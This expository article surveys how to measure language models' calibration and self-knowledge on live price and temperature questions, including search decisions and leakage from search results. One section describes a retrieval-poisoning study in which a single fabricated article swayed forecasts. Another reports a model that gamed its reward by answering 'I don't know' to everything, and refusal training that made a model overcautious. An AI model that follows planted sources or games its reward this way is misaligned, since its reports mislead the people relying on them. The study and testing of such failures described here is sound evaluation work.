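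GPT-4o-mini's 90% ranges contained the correct answer 63% of the time, its 95% ranges 59% and its 99% ranges 64%, so asking for more certainty had almost no effect. The problems are public, so some of the answers may be in the models' training data. But a model that has memorized an answer can easily include it in its range, so contamination would tend to hide overconfidence rather than cause it.

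Epstein and colleagues corrected the ranges by measuring how far the ranges missed on 500 other problems and widening every new range by the same amount. Coverage then came close to the stated level. The correction makes the ranges more useful, but it doesn't make the model better at identifying which answers are doubtful. On live data, it would also need recent questions similar to the new ones, because a correction based on calm summer weather could be too small for the autumn storms.

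### Separating self-monitoring from skill

*Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (Cacioli, 2026) gives an example in which the wrong model gets the better ECE because ECE doesn't measure sensitivity. Model A is right 90% of the time and always states 90% confidence. Model B is right 80% of the time, and states 95% when it is right and 60% when it is wrong. Model A's ECE is zero and Model B's is 0.16, though only Model B's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

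The Brier score does better here. If we apply it to whether each answer is correct, Model A scores 0.090 and Model B 0.074. The reason becomes clear if we group the answers by confidence and split the score into three parts:

$$\text{BS} = \underbrace{\sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}(c_b-a_b)^2}_{\text{miscalibration}} - \underbrace{\sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}(a_b-\bar a)^2}_{\text{resolution}} + \underbrace{\bar a(1-\bar a)}_{\text{uncertainty}}$$

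As in the formula for ECE, $c_b$ and $a_b$ are the confidence and accuracy in each group, and $\bar a$ is the overall accuracy. Resolution measures how well the groups separate right answers from wrong ones. It is zero for Model A and 0.16 for Model B, which more than offsets Model B's miscalibration of 0.074.

The last part depends only on accuracy. It is 0.24 for a model that is right 60% of the time and 0.0475 for one that is right 95% of the time. A model can therefore improve its Brier score by learning more about the subject, without getting better at judging its own answers.

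The interval score mixes the two in the same way. A model with no weather data that gives the correct range of 5.4 to 18.6°C has an expected score of 16.5. A model with a good forecast, whose standard deviation is only 1.5°C, has an expected score of 16.3 if it gives a range of half a degree on either side of that forecast. The scores are nearly equal, although the first model knows little and reports its uncertainty accurately, while the second knows a lot and is badly overconfident. Coverage separates them, at 90% for the first and 26% for the second.

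Measures of sensitivity, such as AUROC (the chance that a right answer has higher confidence than a wrong one), also rise with skill. On a hard task, more answers are guesses, and nobody can tell the lucky guesses from the unlucky ones. Rahnev (2025), in *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition*, compared 17 measures on data from human experiments. The five that did not correct for skill, including AUROC, all rose sharply when the task became easier.

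Psychologists usually correct for skill with a quantity called meta-d′. It builds on d′ ("d-prime"), which measures how well someone can tell two kinds of case apart:

$$d' = z(\text{hit rate}) - z(\text{false alarm rate})$$

The function $z$ converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve. Suppose a model predicts whether tomorrow will be warmer than the seasonal average. It predicts "warmer" for 80% of the days that turn out warmer and 20% of those that don't. Its d′ is 0.84 − (−0.84) = 1.68.

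The theory assumes that the same evidence produces both the answer and the confidence. If the evidence points to a day five degrees above average, the model should say "warmer" with high confidence, and if it points to a fifth of a degree above, the model's confidence should be close to 50%. Meta-d′ is the d′ that an ideal forecaster would need to produce the observed confidence ratings. The M-ratio is meta-d′ divided by d′. It is 1 when the confidence uses all the evidence behind the answers, and 0 when the confidence doesn't help tell right answers from wrong ones. If this model's meta-d′ is 1.26, its M-ratio is 0.75, so its confidence is less informative than the evidence behind its answers would allow.

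Servajean and Servajean measured M-ratios between about 0.65 and 0.90 for GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508. The models judged whether a phrase was positive or negative, whether a sentence came from speech or writing, and whether a "the" had been deleted. DeepSeek had a higher AUROC on the positive-or-negative task than Mistral had on the speech-or-writing task, but a lower M-ratio. DeepSeek's AUROC was higher because its task was easier.

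The M-ratio needs a task with two possible answers, so it doesn't suit questions such as "What will the temperature be?" Treating "right" and "wrong" as the two kinds of case doesn't solve this, because d′ and meta-d′ then both come from the same table of confidence and correctness, and their ratio is close to 1 whatever the model does. Cacioli used this method in an earlier version of the paper and later withdrew the results, but the survey by Liu and colleagues still describes some of them.

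Cacioli now uses information theory to measure how much knowing a model's confidence reduces the uncertainty about whether its answer is right. In the example above, the reduction is 0% for Model A and 100% for Model B. For four small models answering trivia questions, it was between 15% and 30%. This measure works for any question whose answer can be marked right or wrong, but it doesn't estimate how much evidence the model had.

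Mistakes in marking can also distort these measures. Cacioli's original program marked 53% of one model's correct answers as wrong, because it didn't recognise a correct name inside a longer sentence. After the correction, Mistral's model fell from first place to third of four. Live questions about prices and temperatures largely avoid this problem, since a program only has to compare numbers.

### What live questions allow

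A tester can calculate all of these measures on live questions, but they need different kinds of answers and data.

| Measure | What the model gives | What the tester needs |
|---|---|---|
| ECE | A probability | Enough answers in each confidence group |
| Brier skill score | A probability of "yes" | A base rate for each type of question |
| Coverage | A range | A stated level, such as 90% |
| Interval score | A range | The score of a simple baseline's range |
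| AUROC | An answer and a confidence | Both right and wrong answers |
| Information measure | An answer and a confidence | Enough answers at each confidence level, with a correction for chance |
| M-ratio | One of two answers and a confidence | Hundreds of answers of similar difficulty, well above chance |

The M-ratio is the most demanding measure. In *Measuring metacognitive performance*, Guggenmos (2021) recommends at least 400 questions per person and a task on which people are right about 80% of the time. At 60% accuracy, even 1,000 questions give only moderately repeatable results. Rahnev found that M-ratios from 400 questions varied widely when the same people took the test on different days.

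This rules out questions about the direction of share prices. If a model is right 53% of the time, its d′ is about 0.15, and with 1,000 independent questions the standard error is about 0.08. The estimated d′ could easily be half or one and a half times the true value, and because the M-ratio is calculated by dividing by d′, it could take almost any value.

Temperature is more promising. The tester could give the model today's temperature and the seasonal average, and ask whether tomorrow will be warmer or colder than average for the date. If the correlation between today's departure from the average and tomorrow's is 0.8, a model that predicts the same side as today will be right about 80% of the time, the accuracy Guggenmos recommends.

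The questions should also be about equally hard. Guggenmos warns that mixing easy and hard questions inflates the M-ratio, because it is easy to be confident about the easy ones. Comparing each day with its own seasonal average avoids most of this problem, unlike ForecastBench's comparison of a January day with one in July. Difficulty still varies, because today may be eight degrees above average or only half a degree. The tester should therefore also compare the model's confidence on days with similar starting temperatures.

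## When the model may look up the answer

When asked for a current price or temperature, a model with a search tool should look it up and report the value along with the time it applies to. Estimating a wide temperature range from the season would be the wrong response, even if the range were perfectly calibrated.

A search for a future value can find evidence, such as company news or a weather forecast, but not the answer. To measure how much this evidence helps, the tester can ask each question with search on and off, and compare the Brier or interval scores.

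For present values, accuracy mostly shows whether the search worked. To test self-knowledge, the tester has to score the decision to search.

### Scoring the decision to search

*Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) defines over-searching as using a search tool when it can't improve the response, for example because the model already knows the answer. Needless searches waste time and money, and they sometimes lead the model to replace a right answer with a wrong one.

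Suppose a tester asks 100 questions. Sixty are about current prices and temperatures, so the model needs to search. The other forty are about settled facts that the model has answered correctly every time with search switched off. One model's decisions might look like this:

| | Searched | Did not search |
|---|---|---|
| Search needed (60 questions) | 54 | 6 |
| Search not needed (40 questions) | 4 | 36 |

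This model made 90% of the needed searches and searched needlessly on 10% of the other questions. The difference, 80 points, measures how well it told the two kinds of question apart. If every search finds the right value, it compares with three cruder strategies as follows:

| Strategy | Needed searches made | Needless searches made | Difference | Current questions right | All questions right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
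| Selective | 54 of 60 | 4 of 40 | 80 points | 54 | 94 |
| Always search | 60 of 60 | 40 of 40 | 0 points | 60 | 100 |
| Search at random, half the time | 30 of 60 | 20 of 40 | 0 points | 30 | 70 |
| Never search | 0 of 60 | 0 of 40 | 0 points | 0 | 40 |

The model that always searches gets every current question right and has the highest accuracy overall, but it shows no judgement, because it searches whatever the question. It would get full marks on a test made up only of current questions, so the tester needs questions of both kinds. The tester should also publish both search rates, since a difference of zero between them can mean the model always searches or never does.

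### Do models search when they need to?

*Look It Up* (Kale, 2025) tested this with 783 questions about facts from before May 2024 and 288 about facts that had changed after February 2025. One of the older questions asks when the Dodgers last played the Yankees in the World Series before October 2008. One of the newer ones asks who the finance minister of South Sudan is. GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 could search up to twice per question. Kale also asked the older questions with search switched off and recorded the models' confidence in their answers.

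| | GPT-5-mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Newer facts: searched | 87.5% | 91.0% |
| Newer facts: right | 68.4% | 60.8% |
| Older facts: searched | 87% | 78% |
| Older facts: right with search off | 52.3% | 41.4% |
| Older facts: right with search on | 84.6% | 74.7% |

Both models usually searched when they needed to. GPT-5-mini got about 91 of the newer questions wrong, but it had failed to search on only 36 of those. On the other 55 it searched and still answered wrongly, which is a failure of searching rather than self-knowledge.

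The older questions are harder to interpret. Models could have learned the answers in training, but often they hadn't, so many of these searches were useful too. A model that knows what it knows should search more on the questions it would otherwise get wrong. Combining Kale's figures shows that Claude Haiku 4.5 did so only slightly, searching on about 79% of the questions it had got wrong with search off and about 75% of those it had got right.

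The same calculation is impossible for GPT-5-mini because the published figures conflict. They list 438 questions that the model got wrong with search off and searched for when search was on, but its 52.3% accuracy with search off means it got only about 373 questions wrong in total.

Kale is more positive about the models' judgement, partly because of a simulation that allowed a search only when a model's confidence without search was below a threshold. This gave higher accuracy than making the same number of searches at random, so confidence was a useful guide to when to search. Claude Haiku 4.5 seems to have made little use of it when deciding whether to search.

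Searching improved accuracy. On the older questions where Claude Haiku 4.5 searched, it corrected 246 of 363 wrong answers and changed 26 of 244 right answers to wrong ones. But Kale reports that calibration got worse and attributes this to overconfidence. Expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.10 to 0.27 for GPT-5-mini and from 0.14 to 0.26 for Claude Haiku 4.5.

Overconfidence can't be the whole explanation. With search on, GPT-5-mini was wrong 15.4% of the time. If it had stated 100% confidence in every answer, its ECE and Brier score would both have been 0.154, yet the reported Brier score is 0.31. Either the model gave many right answers with low confidence, or the figures contain an error.

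### Searching because of the wording

Pathirage and Srijomkwan (2026), in *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?*, contrasted the two kinds of question much more sharply. They wrote 200 multiple-choice questions from news articles dated 17 and 18 November 2025, and 200 general ones, such as which treaty regulates the trade in conventional arms. Every question had a "not enough information" option. The models got at least 98.5% of the general questions right without searching, so they almost never needed to search for those.

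| Model | Searched on news questions | Searched on general questions | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 91.5% | 1% | 90.5 points |
| Grok 4 Fast | 90% | 1% | 89 points |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 64% | 11% | 53 points |
| Mistral Small | 20% | 0% | 20 points |

Mistral Small was right on 38 of the 39 news questions where it searched. On the 152 where it didn't, it chose "not enough information" 90 times, although a search could have supplied the information. It may have noticed that it didn't know the answer but still not searched, or it may just abstain often on unfamiliar questions.

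Most of the models had instructions to search only for current information or obscure facts they didn't know. GPT-5 mini never received these instructions because of a programming error, so something else must explain why it held back from searching on the general questions.

The models may be using the wording of the questions to decide when to search. A year, "recent" or a similar cue appeared in 117 of the news questions but only one of the general questions. A program with no knowledge of the answers that searched whenever it found such a cue would make 58.5% of the needed searches and 0.5% of the needless ones. That difference of 58 points is larger than two of the four models achieved.

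GPT-5 mini searched on 98% of the news questions with a time cue and 82% of those without one. Grok 4 Fast searched on 99% and 77%, and Mistral Small on 34% and 2%. Time words clearly affect whether the models search, but GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast still searched far more on news questions without a cue than on general questions. Pathirage and Srijomkwan conclude that their scores measure what triggers a search in particular products, not metacognition in a strict sense.

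They also doubt that all the news was new to the models. As far as they know, the articles appeared after the training cutoffs, but they can't inspect the training data, and earlier coverage may have hinted at some of the events. With search off, the models were right on 69% to 79% of the news questions they chose to answer, compared with 25% expected by chance.

They may have succeeded partly by answering only when they had a good idea of the answer. But GPT-5 mini answered 101 questions and got about 73 right. With random guesses on the 99 it declined, it would have got about 49% of all the news questions right, so some answers must have been predictable. One question asks which precious metal fell by 3,900 rupees per 10 grams in New Delhi, and few metals cost enough to fall that much. An exact temperature or closing price is much harder to guess from the question.

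Other news questions had the wrong answer marked as correct, or referred to "the article" without naming it, so even a good search would fail. These flaws may partly explain why GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast searched and then abstained on 12% of news questions.

A tester also needs a reliable record of whether the model searched. Pathirage and Srijomkwan's program counted every response from Gemini 2.5 Flash as a search, so they excluded that model from the comparison. The record for Claude 3.5 Haiku is also unverified. The model abstained after 79 of its 124 apparent searches, sometimes objecting to a "future" or "fictional" date, and the search results may never have reached its final answer. A tester can check for these problems by saving the queries and results instead of relying on a yes-or-no flag.

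### Pages and snippets that contain the outcome

If a tester asks a question after it has resolved, a model with a search tool may find the outcome online. Testers often try to prevent this by telling the search engine to return only pages from before the forecast date.

El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, found that search engines' date filters don't reliably keep out later information. They searched Google for 393 resolved forecasting questions, with the date filter set to the day each question opened. For 71% of the questions, at least one page contained later information that strongly pointed to the answer, and for 41%, at least one page gave the answer outright. On DuckDuckGo the figures were 81% and 55%. A language model made these judgements, and it agreed with human reviewers on about three quarters of a sample.

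One page was a database of missile launches, first published in 2017 but updated through 2023. Another was an old article with a sidebar linking to newer stories. A third gave 2020 as its last update but mentioned that Finland had joined NATO in 2023. What a page omits can also reveal an outcome. If a timeline of conflict between the United States and Iran runs to 2025 without mentioning a war, a model asked whether there would be one by 2024 can infer that there wasn't.

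On 93 questions for which at least one page gave the answer away, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b had a Brier score of 0.24 with no pages, 0.24 with clean pages, and 0.11 with pages that strongly leaked the answer. The average effect of leaks over all questions would be smaller.

To check for updated pages, the tester can save the full text of every page the model opened, look for dates and events after the forecast date, and run the question again without the pages that contain them. Letting the model search only copies saved before the forecast date is safer, and it also prevents the model from inferring the outcome from what later pages don't mention.

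A model can see the answer without opening a page, because search engines show a short extract, or snippet, under each result. *Agentic Time Machine as an Infrastructure for Future-Event Forecasting* (Chai, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Yahoo Finance's page of historical prices for a share. The page keeps the same address and listed date as new prices are added, so it passes a date filter, and the snippet can show the price the model was asked for.

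Chai and colleagues had a language model check every title, snippet and page, and remove anything that was too recent or gave away the answer. On 61 past questions, the scores of five forecasting models fell by 25 to 37 points out of 100. The drop may slightly overstate the leakage, because the filter could also remove old articles that hinted at the outcome. For prices and temperatures, a program can do much of the checking by scanning every saved snippet for the true value and later dates.

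Neither check corrects the order of the results, because today's search engine ranks the pages even when they are old. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" with a date limit of December 2018, before the COVID-19 pandemic, the city's virology institute featured prominently in the results. A tester can reduce this problem by ranking saved pages with a simple word-matching program, though the program will probably find fewer of the useful pages.

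### Copied odds

A forecast stored before the outcome avoids all of these leaks, but the model can still copy someone else's forecast, such as the odds on a betting market. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger report in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that when ForecastBench put market odds in the prompt, GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated with them at 0.994. The model gave exactly the market's figure on 26 of 122 questions, and its median difference from the market was half a percentage point. They warn that more capable models could search for such odds themselves.

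A model can show good judgement by using market odds, because markets are often more accurate than the model. But if the model just repeats a market's 63%, the tester is measuring the market's calibration and learns little about the model's own uncertainty.

*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) calculates that submitting the odds shown in ForecastBench's prompts unchanged would have scored 70.9 in August 2026 on the Brier Index, where always answering 50% scores 50. ForecastBench's own baseline models typically scored 51.5 without the odds and 68.1 with them, so seeing the odds helped them a lot, but copying the odds would have helped more.

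A good independent forecaster will often agree with the market, so a forecast close to the odds doesn't prove copying. The tester can run each question twice, once with betting sites blocked, and see whether the forecast moves towards the odds when they are available. The tester should also compare the model's score with the score the unchanged odds would get, in line with Paleka and colleagues' proposal to measure a model's edge over the crowd. For temperature questions, the tester can use the weather service's published forecast in place of the odds.

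### Fabricated pages

Search results can also be false. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *One Fabrication Is Enough*, added invented news articles to a private archive and asked five recent models about share prices and real betting-market questions. When a model read one fabricated article that contradicted its forecast, it switched its forecast to agree with the article 74% to 82% of the time. A genuine article in its place changed the forecast a third as often.

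Systems that searched more widely were more likely to find the fabricated article. Zhang and Stadie rebuilt two leading forecasting systems from their published descriptions, and these retrieved it in about 90% of runs. The models also couldn't reliably tell the fakes from genuine news. When asked whether a passage was fabricated, they flagged the fakes but also nearly half of the genuine passages.

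Average accuracy hardly changed. A model that predicts the direction of share prices correctly half the time will still be right half the time if it follows fabricated articles that are also right half the time. The tester therefore has to look at how individual forecasts change. One way is to run the same questions with no added article, with a fabricated one and with a genuine one, using a closed archive to keep the fabrication off the public web. For a current price or temperature, the tester can simply compare the model's answer and its source with the official record.

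Zhang and Stadie also gave models two fabricated articles that pointed in opposite directions. A model that monitors its evidence should become less certain when its sources disagree. Instead, the models usually made a confident forecast in one direction, even when their written reasoning mentioned the conflict.

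## What a model can still learn in advance

A model can memorise a good way of answering questions about tomorrow's share price, even though it cannot memorise the price itself. When someone asks for a current price, it can learn to reply that it has no live data. For temperatures, it can learn to give the seasonal average. For future share prices, it can learn to start from the last known price and allow for the typical size of the share's daily moves.

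The volatility method takes one line of arithmetic. If a share's daily moves are independent and follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.5%, there is a 90% chance that its price after $h$ trading days will be within

$$1.645\times 1.5\%\times\sqrt{h}$$

of the last price. For a share at 50 dollars, the 90% range three days ahead is about 47.86 to 52.14 dollars. A spreadsheet could produce such ranges, and their coverage would be close to 90%. A model that has read about the companies could also give wider ranges for a small biotech firm than for a soap maker. Its ranges would then be widest where its errors are largest, as if it were judging its own accuracy, although it would only be using what it knows about companies.

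The habit fails when something is wrong with the model's own information. Suppose a price feed has broken and the model's last price is 15 trading days old. A forecast for three days from now is then an 18-day forecast, so the range should be 10.5% either way instead of 4.3%. A model that monitors what it knows would detect the old date instead of just applying the usual three-day range.

Nobody knows the outcomes of ForecastBench questions when the models answer, so the models can't have learned them in training. Epoch AI describes the benchmark as having no risk of training contamination for this reason, but a model can still learn answering habits from its training data.

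### Uncertainty about the world and about one's own knowledge

If half of the shares rise, a model that gives every share a 50% chance of rising has an ECE of zero and a Brier score of 0.25. A program that prints "0.5" without reading the questions would get the same scores.

Paleka and colleagues give an example in which knowing more makes calibration look worse. One of 100 cardinals will be elected pope, and a forecaster who gives each a 1% chance is perfectly calibrated. A better-informed forecaster gives 10% to each of five favourites, including the eventual winner, and about 0.5% to each of the others. Because 20% of the favourites win when the forecast was 10%, this forecaster's ECE is about 0.01 instead of zero. The Brier score improves with the extra knowledge, falling from 0.0099 to 0.0085.

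Nobody can be certain whether a share will close higher on Friday, but there is a record of whether it closed higher on 14 March 2019 than on the day before. If a model answers 50% about the past date, that implies it doesn't remember what happened. If it does remember that day's price, the answer misstates what it knows. GPT-4o could give the direction of the S&P 500 on 81% of days before its cutoff, so answering 50% every time would have greatly understated its knowledge.

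Tomorrow's weather involves both kinds of uncertainty. Imagine that a weather service can say, for each day, that there is either a 90% or a 10% chance of above-average warmth, and that these probabilities are correct and equally common. A model with no weather data answers 50% every day and has an expected Brier score of

$$(0.5-0.9)^2 + 0.9\times0.1 = 0.16+0.09 = 0.25.$$

Even the weather service would score 0.09, because the weather is partly unpredictable. The other 0.16 of the model's 0.25 comes from what the model doesn't know. For share prices that nobody can predict, the whole 0.25 comes from unpredictability. The model's answer and score are the same in both cases, so they can't show whether it knows that better information about the weather exists.

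### What templates let a developer practise

Paleka and colleagues criticise ForecastBench because all its dataset questions follow a few templates, most of them about how a series of numbers will continue. Researchers became interested in using language models as forecasters because the models might be able to predict one-off events, which ordinary statistical methods can't handle. Questions about the next value in a series mostly test what those methods already do. Paleka and colleagues also see little evidence that doing well on current forecasting tests carries over to forecasting in general.

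Good Judgment points out that some market questions, such as those about the price of a commodity on a given date, are much like the dataset questions, so the market questions are not always more varied.

The advantages of templates are scale and objective scoring. Karger and colleagues use a program that writes a thousand questions every two weeks and marks them without any judgment calls. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* had AI agents write and resolve 1,499 more varied questions, and estimated that about 96% of the questions were clear and about 95% of the resolutions were correct. An error rate of 5% is good for such work, but it distorts calibration at high confidence. If a model is right 99% of the time when it states 99% confidence, and 5% of yes-or-no answers are marked the wrong way round, it will appear to be right only 94% of the time.

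Templates are a more serious problem for a test of self-knowledge than for a test of forecasting. Practising on old temperature questions teaches a model something useful about temperatures, but it also teaches the model how often it is right on questions of that form. The model can then state that figure as its confidence without considering the particular question. If the 62 French weather stations all have daily readings since 2012, they give developers about 300,000 practice questions for each forecast length.

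A tester can keep the data source and the automatic marking but, instead of always asking whether a share will close higher, set the threshold anywhere from well below the current price to well above it. Suppose the true chances of closing above the threshold are 5%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 95%, in equal numbers. Always answering 50% still scores 0.25, but a forecaster who gives the true chances has an expected score of 0.144. The volatility method gets that score too, so a model can still do well with a fixed strategy, as long as it is a better one than always answering 50%. The tester should therefore publish the scores of fixed strategies alongside those of the models.

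### Heuristics that pass for self-knowledge

People also judge their own knowledge by rules of thumb. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (Park, Meyerson and colleagues, 2026) mentions an experiment in which people were more confident of remembering words printed in large type, although this confidence was not meaningfully related to what they later remembered.

Park and colleagues asked models trivia questions and, in separate conversations, whether they knew the answers. They compare how often a model says "yes" when its answer is right and when it is wrong, and express the difference as a d′, which is zero if the two rates are equal. If they instead scored the percentage of questions on which the claim matches the result ("yes" with a right answer or "no" with a wrong one), a model that gets 90% of the questions right could score 90% by always claiming to know.

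| Model | Right answers | Claims that match | Matches if it always said "yes" | Says "yes" when right | Says "yes" when wrong | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 85.2% | 84.7% | 85.2% | 95% | 77% | 0.94 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.7% | 90.7% | 92.7% | 97% | 88% | 0.68 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93.2% | 81.9% | 93.2% | 84% | 53% | 0.95 |

The "yes" rates for right and wrong answers can be calculated from the published figures. All three models would have had more matching claims by answering "yes" every time. Gemini 3 Flash has the most matches but the lowest d′, because it claimed to know the answer to 88% of the questions it got wrong.

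Training a model to refuse can produce the opposite habit, saying "no" too readily. Park and colleagues applied R-Tuning, a method that teaches a model to answer only what it knows, to a small Qwen model. The score that R-Tuning is meant to improve rose from 15% to 93%, and matching claims rose from 60% to 78%. However, d′ fell from 0.44 to −0.24. After training, the model answered only 21% of the questions correctly, so saying "no" to every question would have produced 79% matching claims.

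Training for calibration did slightly better. It cut the ECE of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model from 73% to 2%, but raised d′ only from 0.29 to 0.41. The model had learned its average accuracy but not much about which of its answers were right.

In another experiment, Park and colleagues rewarded a model only for claims that matched its results. The model learned to answer "I don't know" to every trivia question, which made its claims of ignorance true. Rewarding right answers as well solved this, and the d′ of a model with 1.5 billion weights rose from 0.20 to 0.93.

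A further experiment tested whether the model was only recognising familiar topics. The model was first taught the answers to half of a set of questions about invented events, then given the same training on ordinary trivia. Its d′ on the invented events rose from 0.20 to 0.65, though it had not been asked during training whether it knew those facts. This is fairly good evidence that the model was monitoring its own knowledge. The evidence would be weaker if the two halves covered different events, because the model could then succeed by recognising names it had seen.

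A model can also learn to write expressions of uncertainty without connecting them to what it doesn't know. *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression* (2026) examined a language model of classical Chinese whose training texts included such expressions. The model had learned them only as patterns of text. Its internal probabilities carried information about what it didn't know, but it never put this into words by itself.

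### The Delegate Game

One way to keep learned phrases from affecting the test is to have the model act on its confidence instead of describing it. *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2025) does this with the Delegate Game. The model first sees how well an imaginary teammate did on 50 questions. It then answers each new question or passes it to the teammate, trying to get the team as many right answers as possible. A model that knows what it knows will keep the questions it can answer and delegate the rest.

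Ackerman had already asked each of 17 models the same questions without the game, and so knew which questions each model tended to get right. Ackerman then measured how strongly a model's decision to answer correlated with its own earlier success, after removing the effect of cues in the question, such as its topic, its length and how hard people had rated it. The correlation was clearly above zero for many of the models, but no model's exceeded 0.3 on any of the four sets of questions.

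Cues in the questions often predicted the models' decisions at least as well as their own uncertainty did. Models also misread the cues. Several delegated more often when the answer was a number, even though they were better than average at those questions. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet's team ever did better than the stronger partner would have done alone, by 5.4 and 8.6 percentage points on two of the sets. Newer models generally did better, and the newest in the study date from August 2025, so current models may do much better than these results.

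Ackerman acknowledges that some models may have learned during training which types of question they are good or bad at, and may have used that knowledge in the game instead of introspecting. But Ackerman doubts that this explains everything, because models from many developers succeeded, and they did just as well on obscure facts that no developer is likely to have prepared them for. This argument is weaker for live data, because questions about share prices and temperatures are an obvious type, and a developer could easily teach a model how reliable it is on them.

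The game still has an advantage over asking for a confidence rating. When Ackerman asked the models how confident they were, their ratings depended more on cues in the questions than their decisions in the game did. With live data, the teammate could be a weather service with a known record, and the model could pass it any temperature question.

### Training a model to predict its own accuracy

A developer could also train a model directly on its own record of right and wrong answers. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, did this with ten small open-weight models and multiple-choice questions on science, medicine and arithmetic. Before answering, each model predicted its accuracy, defined as the probability it would give to the correct option. The correlation between predicted and true accuracy rose from 0.04 before training to 0.73 afterwards,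 even though the test questions came from topics outside the training set.

Yax and colleagues then asked what the models had learned to predict. They compared accuracy with consistency, which measures how far a model's probabilities are concentrated on one option, whether or not that option is correct:

$$\text{consistency} = 1-\frac{H}{\log M}$$

Here $M$ is the number of options, and $H$ is the entropy of the model's probabilities, which is highest when they are all equal. Suppose a model gives 97% to a wrong option and 1% to each of the other three, including the correct one. Its accuracy is 0.01, but its consistency is 0.88.

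For Qwen3.5-9B on medical questions, trained confidence had a correlation of 0.94 with consistency and 0.81 with accuracy. The model was often very confident on questions where it reliably chose the same wrong answer. On arithmetic, confidence correlated more strongly with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84).

The explanation seems to be how far the test questions were from the training questions. The arithmetic test used easy multiplication, and the training set included harder multiplication and easy addition. The medical test covered specialties that the training set left out. Models trained on arithmetic also switched to following consistency when Yax and colleagues tested them on science or medicine.

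Yax and colleagues call knowledge that works only on questions similar to the training questions "implicit contamination". The model has learned its own track record, much as an outsider could by watching it. Consistency is closer to introspection and carries over to new subjects, but it can't reveal errors that the model makes confidently.

A test built from templates has nearly the same questions each time. A model trained on last year's temperature questions could therefore predict its accuracy on this year's very well but still judge itself poorly on anything else. Yax and colleagues used small models that answered without reasoning, so larger ones may behave differently. A tester can check whether a model's self-knowledge extends beyond the published templates by comparing it on those templates and on a new type of question that the model can't have practised.

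What a model learns from training on one task can carry over to another. *Fine-Tuning Enhances Latent Metacognitive Capability in Language Models* reports that after Llama-3.1-8B was trained on the Delegate Game, its stated confidence in a separate task more closely reflected how uncertain it was between the answer options. The training seems to have connected an existing internal signal to the model's reports. However, that uncertainty is much like the consistency that Yax and colleagues measured, and a model that strongly favors a wrong answer would still report high confidence.

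### Mixing known and unknown values

If every item on a test is about the future, a model that always says "I don't know" gets a perfect score for admitting ignorance. *Know More, Know Clearer* (2026) describes a real case in which a method made a model refuse 98% of unanswerable questions but do poorly on answerable ones, because it rejected questions indiscriminately.

The tester can fix this by mixing in questions about past values that the model knows, worded the same way. For example, "Do you know this company's month-end closing price for this date, to within 2%?" works for any date. To find out which past prices a model knows, the tester asks for each one several times in separate conversations, with search switched off, and counts it as known if the model is right every time.

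Suppose a test has 100 future prices and 100 past prices, and the model knows 60 of the past prices. It should say that it knows those 60 and that it doesn't know the other 140. The strategies below are hypothetical. The last column is the percentage of known past prices that the model claims to know, minus the percentage of unknown past prices that it claims to know.

| Strategy | Future prices (100) | Known past prices (60) | Unknown past prices (40) | All right responses | Difference on past prices |
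|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "I don't know" | 100 | 0 | 40 | 70% | 0 points |
| Always "I know" | 0 | 60 | 0 | 30% | 0 points |
| Deny knowledge of anything after training | 100 | 60 | 0 | 80% | 0 points |
| The same, and deny it for lesser-known companies | 100 | 42 | 24 | 83% | 30 points |
| Check own memory, with some mistakes | 100 | 48 | 30 | 89% | 55 points |

Four of the five strategies score perfectly on the future prices alone. Adding known prices exposes the model that always says "I don't know", which fails on all 60 of them. It would also expose a model like GPT-5, which said it didn't know many prices that it could pick out.

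A model can still score 80% by looking only at the date. So besides mixing past and future prices, the test needs past prices that the model doesn't know, from the same period as those it does. Any rule based on the date alone scores zero when these two groups are compared. The future prices still help check that the model doesn't claim to know what nobody can know.

Rewording the questions helps to rule out habits tied to one phrase. Park and colleagues also put their questions in a form that let the model reply "I don't know" instead of answering. They counted how often the model's choice agreed with both its claim to know and its actual result. For the Qwen model with 3 billion weights, all three agreed on 29% of questions before the combined training and 60% afterwards.

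### Following its own knowledge or a shared sense of difficulty

The strategy based on famous companies earns 30 points without any check of the model's memory, and real models do something similar. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) found that models typically rated their confidence at 5 for famous subjects and 3 for obscure ones. Among the obscure subjects, whether a model knew the fact explained only about 2% of the variation in its confidence. Fame would be a poor guide to which share prices a model remembers, since GPT-4o recalled Meta's month-end prices almost exactly but was far off for Apple's.

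*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) discusses a model that could tell things it knew about from things it didn't, and concludes that separate circuits can do this without the model examining its own internal activity. *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (2025) estimates how much of models' success at predicting their own errors comes from cues in the question. After removing that part, it finds much less self-awareness than earlier work reported.

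If models rely on such cues, they should all doubt the same questions. Moran, Whiting and Yao (2026), in *LLM Metacognition*, asked 19 models whether they could answer questions from SQuAD without the passages that normally go with them. A model's average confidence had almost no relationship with its average accuracy. The pattern of "yes" and "no" answers fitted a single scale of difficulty, on which the models differed mainly in where they stopped saying "yes". By adjusting one internal setting of another model, Mistral-7B, the researchers could reproduce each model's answers with about 80% agreement. (Some of that is chance. Two models that each say "yes" to a random 80% of questions agree 68% of the time.)

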